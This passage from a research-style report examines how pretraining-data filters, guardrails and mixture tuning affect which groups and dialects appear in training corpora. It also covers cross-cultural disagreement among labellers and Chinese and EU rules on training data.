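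The sample was full of disputed cases, so it doesn't show that 88.5 percent of everything the filters flag is harmless. The result does suggest that human review is most useful for such cases. But two students are no more representative than the twelve who judged ImageNet's categories, and a classifier trained on their answers would repeat their judgments across the whole corpus.

Reviewing disagreements also can't reveal harm that every system misses, though using different kinds of system helps. Among 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, each guardrail marked between 1.5 and 4.2 percent as unsafe, often for reasons the filters don't cover, such as privacy.

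### Sorting the web by topic and format

Developers can also create the categories that web text lacks. WebOrganizer, built by Wettig and colleagues, labels each page with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, or kinds of page. A forum thread about recovering from breast surgery would have the topic "Health" and the format "Comment Section", which includes discussion forums.

The team drafted the categories after studying existing web directories. It then had the language model Llama 3.1 sort sample pages, read the results, and revised the definitions. For example, it merged comment sections with discussion forums because models could not reliably tell them apart. It then trained two small classifiers to reproduce Llama's labels and ran them on a corpus of 200 billion tokens. As with ImageNet, people still reviewed a short list of categories, but programs assigned pages to them.

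These categories don't separate harmful pages from harmless ones. Only the "Adult" topic is close to a category of harm, and a racist essay might end up under "Politics" or "History" with everything else on the subject. But sorting pages into these categories can show how a filter changes a corpus. Wettig and colleagues measured the mix of topics and formats that the quality filter FineWeb-Edu kept, then picked random pages in the same proportions. A model trained on the random pages achieved 84 percent of the filter's improvement in test scores, so most of the filter's benefit came from favouring certain subjects and kinds of page. A developer could check a harm filter the same way, for instance to see whether it had removed a third of all health forums.

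Datakit sorts a much larger corpus of 25.25 trillion tokens, drawn from 152 open datasets. After removing duplicates, it uses a model to turn each document into a list of numbers and clusters documents with similar lists. In the files that Marin (2026) published, 5,000 clusters are merged into 40 topics. Another model scores each document's quality and places it in one of five bands, which gives 200 combinations of topic and quality. Clustering avoids the work of defining categories, but the clusters can be harder to interpret. When Wettig and colleagues tried it on their own corpus, the clusters mostly followed topic and hardly reflected format.

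Datakit also handles withdrawn data better than ImageNet could. It downloads each dataset from its original publisher, and Marin doesn't republish copies. If a publisher deletes something, the next build of the corpus won't include it, but nobody can then rebuild the old corpus exactly.

### Choosing how often to sample each group

Once the documents are in groups, a developer can decide what share of the training data each group should make up. WebOrganizer and Datakit both train many small models on different mixtures, test them, and fit a statistical model that predicts test scores from the shares. They then search for the mixture with the best predicted score and use it to train a larger model. Datakit needed just over 1,000 small training runs.

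Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models to choose the topic shares and another 512 to choose the format shares. Doing the same for all 576 combinations would have taken a lot of compute, so they multiplied each topic's share by each format's share. If "Health" should make up 10 percent of training and "Comment Section" 5 percent, comment sections about health get 0.5 percent. A larger model trained on the combined mixture averaged 54.6 percent on nine tests, up from 51.6 percent without rebalancing.

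The team tuned its shares for two of those tests. Tuning for MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects, led to a mixture with much more science, history and health. Tuning for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, led to more pages on hobbies and fashion and many more tutorials. Neither test measures whether a model understands different dialects or describes different groups fairly. Datakit's shares are likewise tuned for benchmark scores. A group of documents can therefore lose most of its share because it doesn't help with exam questions, even if it contains much of the corpus's text by or about some community.

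Tuning for representation would require labels for the communities, with all the difficulties of author, subject and dialect, and a test that measures how well a model serves each one. It would also need a different objective. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), whose *Olmix* describes the method used for the open model Olmo 3, choose the shares p that minimise a model's average error over n tests:

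minimise (1/n) × Σ errorᵢ(p)

An average can hide a group that does badly. Suppose one mixture gives error rates of 10 percent for speakers of one dialect and 30 percent for speakers of another, while a second mixture gives 18 and 24 percent. The first has the lower average, 20 percent against 21, but the second is better for the worse-off group. A developer who cares most about that group could minimise the largest error instead:

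minimise the largest error_g(p) over all groups g

Chen and colleagues found that the number of training runs grows in proportion to the number of groups, and they use 3(m + 1) runs for m groups, or 603 runs for 200 groups. Splitting each group into ten dialects would produce 2,000 groups and require 6,003 runs. Tuning the dialects separately and multiplying the shares would add only 33 runs to the original 603. But this assumes that dialect is unrelated to topic and format, which is doubtful because dialect is probably much more common in comment sections than in academic papers.

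For small communities, the supply of text may be the tightest limit. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a model can train on the same text up to four times with almost no loss of performance. Suppose a corpus contains 5 billion tokens in some dialect and the model trains on 10 trillion tokens in total. Four passes over the dialect text would raise its share from 0.05 to 0.2 percent. To raise it much further, the developer would have to find more text or accept the loss of performance from heavier repetition.

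### Which methods transfer

| Image method | Does it work for text? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing every category by hand | No | Web text has no closed list of labels, and there are too many documents to read |
| Hash matching | In part | It finds exact copies and long excerpts, but not paraphrases or translations |
| Testing whether a picture can show a label | No | The nearest question is whether a passage uses, quotes or discusses a word, which depends on context |
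| Balancing by perceived gender, skin colour and age | In part | A text's author, subject and dialect can point to different groups |
| Withdrawing a dataset | In part | New builds can leave out deleted text, but old copies and trained models keep it |
| Classifiers with human review of hard cases | Yes | Programs read everything and people read a small selection, though both make mistakes about context |
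| Reweighting | Yes | Developers can change how often they sample any group they can identify, but can't replace missing text |

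## Whose words and pictures do filters remove by mistake?

Filters mistakenly remove text by or about some groups more often than others. The clearest evidence is for pages that mention gay and lesbian people and for writing in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Filters for offensive content also tend to remove more text about women than about men, though the difference is sometimes tiny. Quality filters do the opposite.

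### What C4's word list deleted

Dodge and colleagues examined the pages that C4's word list had deleted, using a copy of the dataset made without that step. They used a program to sort 100,000 of these pages into 50 clusters with similar vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

They also searched for words that describe gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. The list was most likely to delete pages with words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "bisexual". In a small sample they read, 22 percent of the deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these discussed same-sex marriage.

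To study dialect, the team used a program that estimates which group's English a text most resembles. Its developers had trained it on 60 million tweets with known locations, together with census figures on race. The word list removed 42 percent of the pages that the program classified as African American English, 32 percent of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2 percent of those it classified as White-aligned English.

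However, the dialect program makes many mistakes on web pages. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English judged 1,054 texts from C4 that the program had assigned to the dialect. They found features of the dialect in 44.7 percent of the texts to which the program gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23 percent of those to which it gave a probability above 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne.

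The 42 percent therefore includes many pages that contain hip-hop vocabulary but no African American English, and the true figure for the dialect could be higher or lower. A second program, based on grammar instead of vocabulary, supports the general finding. Deas and colleagues used it to search for 17 constructions, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and all of them were less frequent after filtering with the word list.

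### Why classifiers mistake dialect for abuse

A toxicity classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so it can learn their misunderstandings. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) give an example in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. Perspective API scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6 percent for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95 percent, although speakers of African American English understand the second sentence as harmless.

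Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two popular collections of labelled tweets. The first classifier flagged as offensive 46.3 percent of the tweets in African American English that the labellers had not considered offensive, compared with 9.0 percent for White-aligned English. The second wrongly labelled 26.0 percent of non-abusive tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5 percent for White-aligned English. The first classifier also passed 7.9 percent of offensive or hateful White-aligned tweets as harmless, compared with 1.1 percent of those in African American English.

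These rates treat the labellers' judgments as correct. If the labellers mistook harmless dialect for abuse, the real rate of false positives is higher. In the first collection, tweets in African American English were much more likely to be labelled "offensive" (r = 0.42). This may be partly because its creators gathered tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech database, a method that also finds reclaimed slurs.

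Tweets are much shorter than most web pages, so the same classifier may behave differently on a web corpus. Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages. Thirteen gave lower average scores to pages in African American English than to pages in White-aligned English, which makes their removal more likely. But the team chose the pages with the same dialect program, accepting only those it gave a probability of at least 0.8. In C4, the native speakers had found African American English in fewer than a third of the texts that met this threshold. Some of the low scores may therefore belong to lists of rappers' names, which a quality filter ought to remove.

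A model can also become worse at predicting text in a dialect when developers train it to avoid toxicity. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four methods of reducing toxicity to GPT-2 and measured its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. One method, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it generates text, made perplexity 2.1 times as high on harmless White-aligned tweets and 4.3 times as high on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

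One of the four detoxification methods that Xu and colleagues tested has an adjustable strength. Before the method was applied, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned versions of the same tweets. At the strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. These figures don't measure the damage a pretraining filter does, because Xu and colleagues changed a model that had already finished pretraining. But all four methods relied on labelled comments, and a pretraining filter that learned from similar labels would probably discard the same kinds of text.

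### Counting the people in removed sentences

Counting the people a text names avoids having to guess its dialect. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that hardly any developers had measured whom their filters remove. They therefore ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English documents.

A program found people's names in these documents and looked up their gender and origin in a database of 10.8 million people, built mainly from Wikidata. The study divides people into Western and "post-colonial", a category that also includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. Each sample contained an average of 128,025 mentions of people in the database. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

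| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mentions before filtering* | 85,276 | 15,272 | 22,185 | 5,292 |
| C4's word list (Shutterstock) | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
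| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word lists and toxicity classifiers always affect women most. This is true of C4's word list, which removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. It is also true of Dolma's classifier and profanity-check, which removed mentions of Western women at three to four times the rate for Western men.

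Perspective removed mentions of women and men at almost the same rate. It removed about 29 mentions of Western women per sample, and would have removed about 24 at the men's rate. It removed mentions of post-colonial women at no higher a rate than mentions of men. Hatebase, a list of mainly racist and misogynist terms, removed more mentions of women than of men among people of each origin, but it removed mentions of post-colonial men at a higher rate than mentions of Western women.

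The quality filters removed far more text than the others, and they removed mentions of men at a higher rate than mentions of women. Stranisci and Hardmeier set this result aside because quality filters don't reliably detect harm, so the loss of mentions of men can't be a side effect of detecting it. That is reasonable for a study of harm filters, but the quality filters matter more for the finished corpus. Women account for 21.5 percent of mentions before filtering. At the rates in the table, their share would fall to 21.2 percent after C4's word list but rise to 24.7 percent after the OpenWebText filter.

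The table also doesn't show how many of the removals were mistakes. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation for Western women in the sentences that a word list or toxicity classifier flagged, but it was not in their top five before filtering. For post-colonial women, "model" entered the top five in the flagged sentences. Men's occupations were much the same in the flagged sentences as before filtering. Part of the difference between women and men therefore probably comes from pornographic text that the filters were supposed to find. OpenAI faced the same uncertainty when its filter for DALL·E 2 removed more pictures of women than of men.

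The study also misses people who aren't in the database, which skews toward men and Westerners, and people mentioned without a name. It applied C4's word list to single sentences, whereas C4's creators deleted every page that contained a listed word. The real filter must therefore have removed more mentions than the table suggests, including those in harmless sentences elsewhere on the page.

### Transgender people and the 2026 audit

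*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, the June 2026 audit of four filters and three guardrails (models that check a chatbot's input and output), also covers transgender people. It gives the following shares of flagged sentences for each group.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
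| Dolma's hate classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT (classifier) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Of the four filters, only C4's word list flagged transgender people more often than cisgender (non-transgender) people. Hatebase flagged them less often because its slurs target other groups. All three guardrails also flagged transgender people more often.

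These rates are high because the team calculated them only from the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. They don't show that C4's word list would remove 76.8 percent of all sentences about transgender people, or that it removes such sentences more often than others. Suppose the four filters together flag 100 of 1,000 sentences about transgender people, and the word list flags 77 of those. The word list then removes 7.7 percent of the original 1,000. Suppose the filters also flag 200 of 1,000 sentences about cisgender people, and the word list flags 97 of those, which is 9.7 percent of the original 1,000. The audit's method would give rates of 77 percent for transgender people and 48.5 percent for cisgender people, although the word list removed more sentences about cisgender people.

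The same selection affects the guardrails' results. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with C4's word list far more than with any other filter, and that list consists largely of sexual terms. If the flagged sentences about transgender people contain more sexual language than the other flagged sentences, the guardrails would flag them more often even if they treated both groups alike. Repeating the comparison on a random sample of sentences, flagged or not, would show how much of the difference remains.

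The results for Central America also need caution. C4's word list flagged 99.3 percent of the sentences that mentioned the region, and Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7 percent, but Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1 percent. Rates this near 100 percent could come from a batch of nearly identical pages, such as sexual advertisements. The team's error margins would not reflect this, because they treat every sentence as independent.

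The guardrails warned about some sentences that no filter had flagged, which suggests what the filters miss. About two thirds of Llama Guard's warnings on these sentences concerned intellectual property or privacy, which the filters were not designed to detect. But MD-Judge marked 2,948 of these sentences as toxic or demeaning, which three of the filters are meant to detect. Some of these warnings are probably wrong, because guardrails also make mistakes.

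### What two readers would have kept

Two linguistics students judged 500 of the audit's most disputed sentences. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences that filters had flagged and 91.3 percent of those that guardrails had flagged. One sentence they wanted to keep came from a review that praised a young lesbian character and a Black drag queen.

The students' 85 percent agreement sounds more impressive than it is. Two people who want to keep nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

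κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The students' kappa was 0.46. With an observed agreement of 0.85, the chance agreement must have been about 0.72:

(0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46

The students disagreed about roughly 75 of the 500 sentences, so they agreed on about 85 percent. Two people who each kept a random 83 percent of the sentences would agree on 72 percent by chance, so the students achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over chance.

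Their written reasons show how hard some of these decisions were. One comment criticised an advertisement for webcam performers for objectifying sex workers. Another supported keeping an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. The most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information (given 76 times), followed by political viewpoints (54). The most common reason for removing one was the sexualised portrayal of sex workers (41).

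The result is still useful evidence that filters flag many harmless sentences, because many of the flagged sentences would be harmless even if the students had made a lot of mistakes. The team didn't report the students' decisions by group, so the result is much weaker evidence about which groups lose the most harmless text.

### Pictures that CLIP leaves out

Filters that aren't meant to detect harm can also change who appears in an image collection. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied the CLIP filter, which keeps a picture only if its caption seems to match. They applied it to 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp CommonPool and kept the 30 percent with the highest scores, as DataComp's creators had done.

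Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed the CLIP filter less often than captions with other identity words. C4's word list had a similar effect on web pages, although it works differently. The CLIP filter also favoured some stereotypes. Among captions containing "technology" or "career", those that mentioned men passed more often than those that mentioned women. The reverse was true for captions containing "queen" or "valentines".

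The team ran an Amazon face-analysis program on 100,000 pictures and examined about 11,000 that showed exactly one face. There were 42.1 percent more pictures of men than of women before filtering and 63.9 percent more afterwards, so women's share fell from about 41 to 38 percent. Girls passed the filter more often than boys, but older women passed less often than older men.

Hong and colleagues describe a pattern in which the filter removes a larger share of groups that were already rare. Their results for gender and language mostly fit this pattern, but their results for race don't. They estimated race by comparing each face with portraits of people who had stated their own race. Faces resembling those of Asian people passed the filter least often, followed by White, Latino and Black faces. White faces made up about two thirds of the sample, yet the filter removed them more often than Latino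 or Black faces.

Language had a larger effect. English captions passed 48 percent of the time, more often than captions in any other language, and most of the languages with the next-highest rates were Western European. OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, so an accurate caption in another language can get a low score. Pictures from websites in non-Western countries also passed less often, sometimes even when their captions were in English.

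The study doesn't establish why the filter treats these groups differently. If pages about a particular group tend to have poor captions, the filter may be correctly removing pictures that don't match their captions. The face program and the race estimates also make mistakes. But even correct removals leave fewer pictures of the group for a model to learn from.

The CLIP filter is also a poor safeguard against harmful pictures. The team found 4,104 pairs that had passed DataComp's own harm filters but came from websites that the internet company Cloudflare had classed as unsafe for reasons such as pornography or violence. Of these, 1,038 pairs, or 25 percent, also passed the CLIP filter, which is not much lower than the 30 percent for the whole collection.

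### Attempts to reduce the mistakes

The simplest remedy is to stop using word lists, as Dodge and colleagues recommend. Deas and colleagues counted 280,604 documents in African American English in C4 with the word list and 447,032 without it. Most of these documents may not really contain the dialect. Even without the list, they make up only 0.11 percent of the corpus, so changing the filter can do little about the supply of such text.

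Dropping the list also brings back text that speakers of the dialect may not want a model to learn from. In the filtered version of C4, the three native speakers considered 28.9 percent of the texts with features of the dialect inappropriate for a model to write, and thought 24.5 percent reinforced stereotypes. Both shares were higher in the unfiltered version. But the speakers hardly agreed on what was inappropriate (κ = 0.19), and their agreement on stereotypes was no better than chance (κ = −0.02). They also thought about half of these texts in the filtered version were probably not by native speakers. Some came from companies that imitated the dialect in their advertising.

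Another approach is to improve the labels that classifiers learn from. Sap and colleagues asked workers to judge 1,351 tweets, with five workers per tweet in each version of the task. When workers saw only the text of a tweet in African American English, they said 42.5 percent of the time that it could offend someone. This fell to 33.1 percent when the instructions named the dialect, and to 30.1 percent when the instructions asked workers to consider the author's likely race.

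This is a large change for such a small addition to the instructions, but three quarters of the workers were White, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Sap and colleagues didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment doesn't show how many false positives the labels would prevent. To use the method on web pages, a developer would first have to identify the dialect, and the program Sap and colleagues used for this did badly on C4.

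Developers can also test a classifier on several dialects before they use it. Stranisci and Hardmeier mention Dolma's creators as a rare example of a team that tested its toxicity filter this way. Such a test can reveal a bias, but developers still have to correct it. Deas and colleagues classified 0.12 percent of Dolma's documents as African American English, compared with 0.07 percent of C4's, but the difference may not come from the test, because Dolma also includes text from other sources, such as Reddit.

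*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* recommends that developers publish each word list with figures on how often it flags different groups, and that they consult members of those groups. The team hasn't tested whether either step reduces mistakes. Hong and colleagues leave the design of a fairer image filter to future work. OpenAI's reweighting for DALL·E 2 has the best measured result of these remedies, though it restored the balance without restoring the deleted pictures.

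## Who decides what is harmful when cultures disagree?

Whether a removal is a mistake depends on who defines harm. Most researchers who study filters would call the deletion of a harmless page about same-sex marriage a false positive, but a government that bans such pages would call it a success. Every filter relies on someone's definition of harm. C4's word list came from the stock-photo company Shutterstock, and Google filters Gemini's data according to its own policies. Dolma's classifiers reflect the views of the people who labelled their examples, and ImageNet's "sensitive" labels reflect those of twelve students. In China, a national standard defines much of what counts as harmful.

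### How much labellers disagree

People can disagree a great deal even within one country. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words. The participants then answered questions about their beliefs. Those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, which include denying that racial inequality exists, tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (r = −0.57), while those who thought that hate speech does serious harm tended to rate them as more racist (r = 0.53).

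The participants' race mattered less than their beliefs. On average, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants rated them 3.59. A developer who recruits labellers of different races will therefore still get labels that depend heavily on the labellers' beliefs.

Fifteen posts are very few, so the team also had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six raters per post. Raters who scored higher on racist beliefs again tended to give anti-Black posts lower ratings. On the same posts, Perspective API's toxicity scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (r = 0.29) than with those of people who scored low (r = 0.17). This difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues call the comparison a pilot.

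*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) compared how people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled 1,580 English posts, many found by searching for words used as insults. Five annotators from each country labelled every post as hate or not, and the majority decided the country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2 percent of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7 percent, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0 percent.

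Much of this disagreement has little to do with nationality. On average, groups of annotators from two countries reached different verdicts on 21.2 percent of the posts. When the team drew random panels of five from all 25 annotators of a post, two panels differed almost as often, on about 19 percent. The gap between Singapore and South Africa is too large to be chance, but the team recruited its Singaporean annotators through a different platform from the others, which may explain part of the gap.

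Some disagreements came from missing knowledge. One example was a joke that trees had been planted in Harlem as free public transport. Panels from four countries labelled it hate, but South Africa's did not, perhaps because fewer of its annotators knew that Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood of New York. Two of the researchers examined 400 disputed posts and most often attributed the disagreement to sarcasm, followed by personal views on divisive subjects.

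Developers increasingly use language models to label the examples used to train filters, and these labels can also match one country's judgments better than another's. GPT-4's labels matched the American judgments on 80.6 percent of the posts that Lee and colleagues studied, and the Singaporean judgments on 74.7 percent. Naming a country in the prompt did not bring GPT-4's labels closer to that country's judgments.

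For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight world regions, including countries outside the English-speaking world. The participants all read English well, and they rated 4,554 English-language online comments for offensiveness. The researchers chose half of the comments because earlier labellers had disagreed about them, and another 40 percent because they mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation. The results therefore show which subjects divide people, but not how often people would disagree about ordinary web text.

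Comments about social groups divided the regions most. The standard deviation of the regions' verdicts, which is 0 when all regions agree, averaged 0.47 for these comments, compared with 0.41 for those chosen because of earlier disagreement. Both Western and non-Western regions were split over a comment that blamed feminism for transgender athletes and students. The verdict was "offensive" in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania, and "not offensive" in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian and Chinese cultural spheres. But some regions had only three raters for a comment, so one person could change the verdict.

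People from the same region also disagreed with one another. Agreement within regions was only 0.09 to 0.14, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Raters from the Chinese cultural sphere agreed with each other no more than they did with people elsewhere. A separate filter for each region would still conflict with the judgments of many people who live there.

### How the counting rule decides

When annotators disagree, the developer needs a rule for combining their answers into one label, and the choice of rule can decide the outcome. Suppose ten annotators, eight from the majority religion and two from a religious minority, read a joke about the minority's food rules. Two of the eight flag it as harmful, and so do both minority annotators. Under a majority vote, the joke is labelled harmless because only four of the ten flagged it. If the developer instead gives the two groups equal weight,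 the joke is labelled harmful, because the average of their flag rates (25% and 100%) is above half.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove if most annotators flag it | 4 of 10 (40%) | Keep |
| Remove if the average of the two groups' rates is above 50% | (25% + 100%) / 2 = 62.5% | Remove |
| Remove if most members of any one group flag it | 2 of 2 in the minority (100%) | Remove |

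Under a majority vote, the two minority annotators would need at least four of the others to agree with them to get a passage removed, while the third rule gives each group a veto.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, measured how often cultural differences in safety judgments appear in real data. Among 1,062 candidate papers, they found only eight safety datasets that recorded both where raters came from and demographics such as age and gender. In six of the eight, a rater's cultural background helped predict the ratings even after the researchers controlled for demographics.

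The team then used the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, to sort countries into four groups by whether their people lean toward traditional or secular values and whether they emphasize security or self-expression. They counted the items that exactly one group would probably judge unsafe. In the four datasets with more than 800 usable items, these made up 10.9 to 13.9 percent. One was a comment that called the Catholic Church disgusting. All five raters from traditional countries that emphasize self-expression flagged it, but none of the eight from secular countries that emphasize self-expression did.

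The four datasets include those of Lee and Davani, so this is partly a new analysis of the same disagreements. Some of the 10 percent is also likely to be chance, because a group needed only three raters to count. The method starts by assuming that every possible rate of objection in a group is equally likely, and then updates this with the votes. If two of three raters flag an item, the probability that most people in their group would object is:

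P(rate above 0.5, given 2 flags and 1 pass) = 11/16 ≈ 0.69

This probability is above the team's cut-off of 0.5, so the item counts as culturally sensitive if the other groups clearly consider it safe. If one of the two raters who flagged the item had changed their mind, the probability would have been 5/16, or 0.31. With a stricter cut-off of 0.7, which two flags out of three can't reach, the share falls to about 3 percent.

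Giving every group a veto would remove such items, but a veto can also silence people within the group. Suppose a gay man from the religious minority in the example writes about coming out to his family. None of the eight majority annotators flags his text, but both minority annotators do, because they feel it insults their faith. A majority vote would keep the text, but the veto would delete it, even though its author belongs to the group the veto is meant to protect.

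Letting each group veto passages also removes more text as the number of groups grows. If each of eight groups objects to 3 percent of the passages that a majority would keep, and their objections are unrelated, the filter removes 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22 percent, of those passages.

### Filtering in languages other than English

A filter for a multilingual corpus often applies one language community's judgments to another. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, describe a public competition in which classifiers learned from labelled English comments and then had to detect toxic comments in Spanish, Italian, Turkish, French, Portuguese and Russian. Training this way saves the cost of labelling comments in each language. But if the English labellers considered a certain kind of insult harmless, the classifier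 will tend to let it through in Turkish, even if Turkish speakers consider it harmful.

Another method is to translate a text into English and score the translation. This can work well because English classifiers are the most developed, but a translation program can remove or add an insult. Translation is least reliable for dialects and for texts that mix languages, such as the blend of Hindi and English that many Indians use online.

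Both methods can misjudge local idioms and reclaimed slurs. Dan and colleagues warn that filtering may therefore remove too much text in minority varieties of a language. Their survey contains no new measurements, so it can't show how much text each language loses. The loss would matter most for languages with little text on the web, because a developer has less to replace it with.

### Chinese and European rules

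China regulates what training data may contain. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, is a national standard for generative AI services offered to the public. It took effect in November 2025. Before collecting data from a source, a developer has to check a random sample, and can't use the source if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy information". After collecting the data, the developer has to repeat the check and then filter all of the data with keywords, classifiers, human reviewers or other methods.

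A source can be a single website, a data supplier or an open dataset, and the choice affects which pages pass the 5 percent test. A website where half the pages are banned material would fail on its own, but the same pages might pass as a small part of a large dataset. Later filtering would then have to remove the banned ones.

The standard lists 29 kinds of illegal and unhealthy information in four groups. The first, content that violates "socialist core values", includes harm to the national image and incitement to overthrow the socialist system, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography. The second covers discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief, gender or age. The other two cover commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, and violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. An earlier technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for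 Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, defined the same term more narrowly, as 11 illegal and 9 unhealthy types of online information.

Filters in other countries also target much of this list, including pornography, ethnic hatred and terrorism. The political items differ because they protect the state rather than the people a text might hurt. They also receive more attention. The standard recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each risk in the first group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination.

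The Chinese standard also recommends pass rates for testing data. In a random sample of at least 4,000 items, human reviewers should find at least 96 percent free of the listed risks. In a sample of at least a tenth of the data, software should find at least 98 percent acceptable. A dataset could pass these tests and still contain a lot of banned material, since 4 percent of a billion documents is 40 million. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the standard, considers it unclear whether China can enforce the stricter requirements, given the competition among its AI companies and how fast they release models.

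A companion standard covers data for pretraining and fine-tuning. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the draft, explains that "safety" in the standard includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. China issued a final version in April 2025, but CSET had not found a public copy of the full text when it published the translation.

Chinese institutions also compile approved text. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. In September 2026, *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (Cowhig, 2026) reported the announcement of the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0, a curated collection of Chinese text. Cowhig suggests that its compilers may have filtered out ideologically suspect material, but gives no examples. Such a corpus also has a use unrelated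 to ideology, which is to supply more Chinese text, since Common Crawl contains about ten times as many English pages as Chinese ones.

The European Union instead requires disclosure. Under its AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary must include details about the removal of illegal content. The trade publication PYMNTS gives child sexual abuse and terrorist material as examples. According to the law firm WilmerHale's guide, *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the requirement took effect in August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

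The guide describes this part of the summary as a narrative account, so a company could probably leave out its thresholds and the amount of text it removed, as most technical reports do. The requirement concerns illegal content, so a company can choose whether to mention that it also deletes lawful but offensive text. Outsiders will learn more about European filtering than before, but perhaps not enough to work out whose text it removes.

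### Can the same filters serve a censor?

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods developers use to make models safe are also tools for censorship. A classifier that finds bomb-making instructions works the same way as one that finds accounts of a massacre, and only the training examples differ. Of the methods they compare, pretraining filtering is the hardest to misuse, because it takes a lot of computing power and access to the whole training process. It also has the deepest effect, because a model trained without any text about an event can't describe it unless later training or a user supplies the information.

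Their main evidence comes from China, where, according to press reports they cite, AI companies begin by filtering politically problematic information out of their data. They also point to studies in which Western models gave censored answers to questions in Simplified Chinese. They attribute this to the available Chinese text, much of which has passed through state censorship. If they are right, a government can influence a foreign model without contacting its developer, and a developer who filters nothing still trains on what censors have left online.

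Ball and Hackemann accept that societies draw the line between free speech and hate speech in different places. They therefore call something misuse only if it meets at least one of two conditions:

- It violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information.
- It serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor challenge it.

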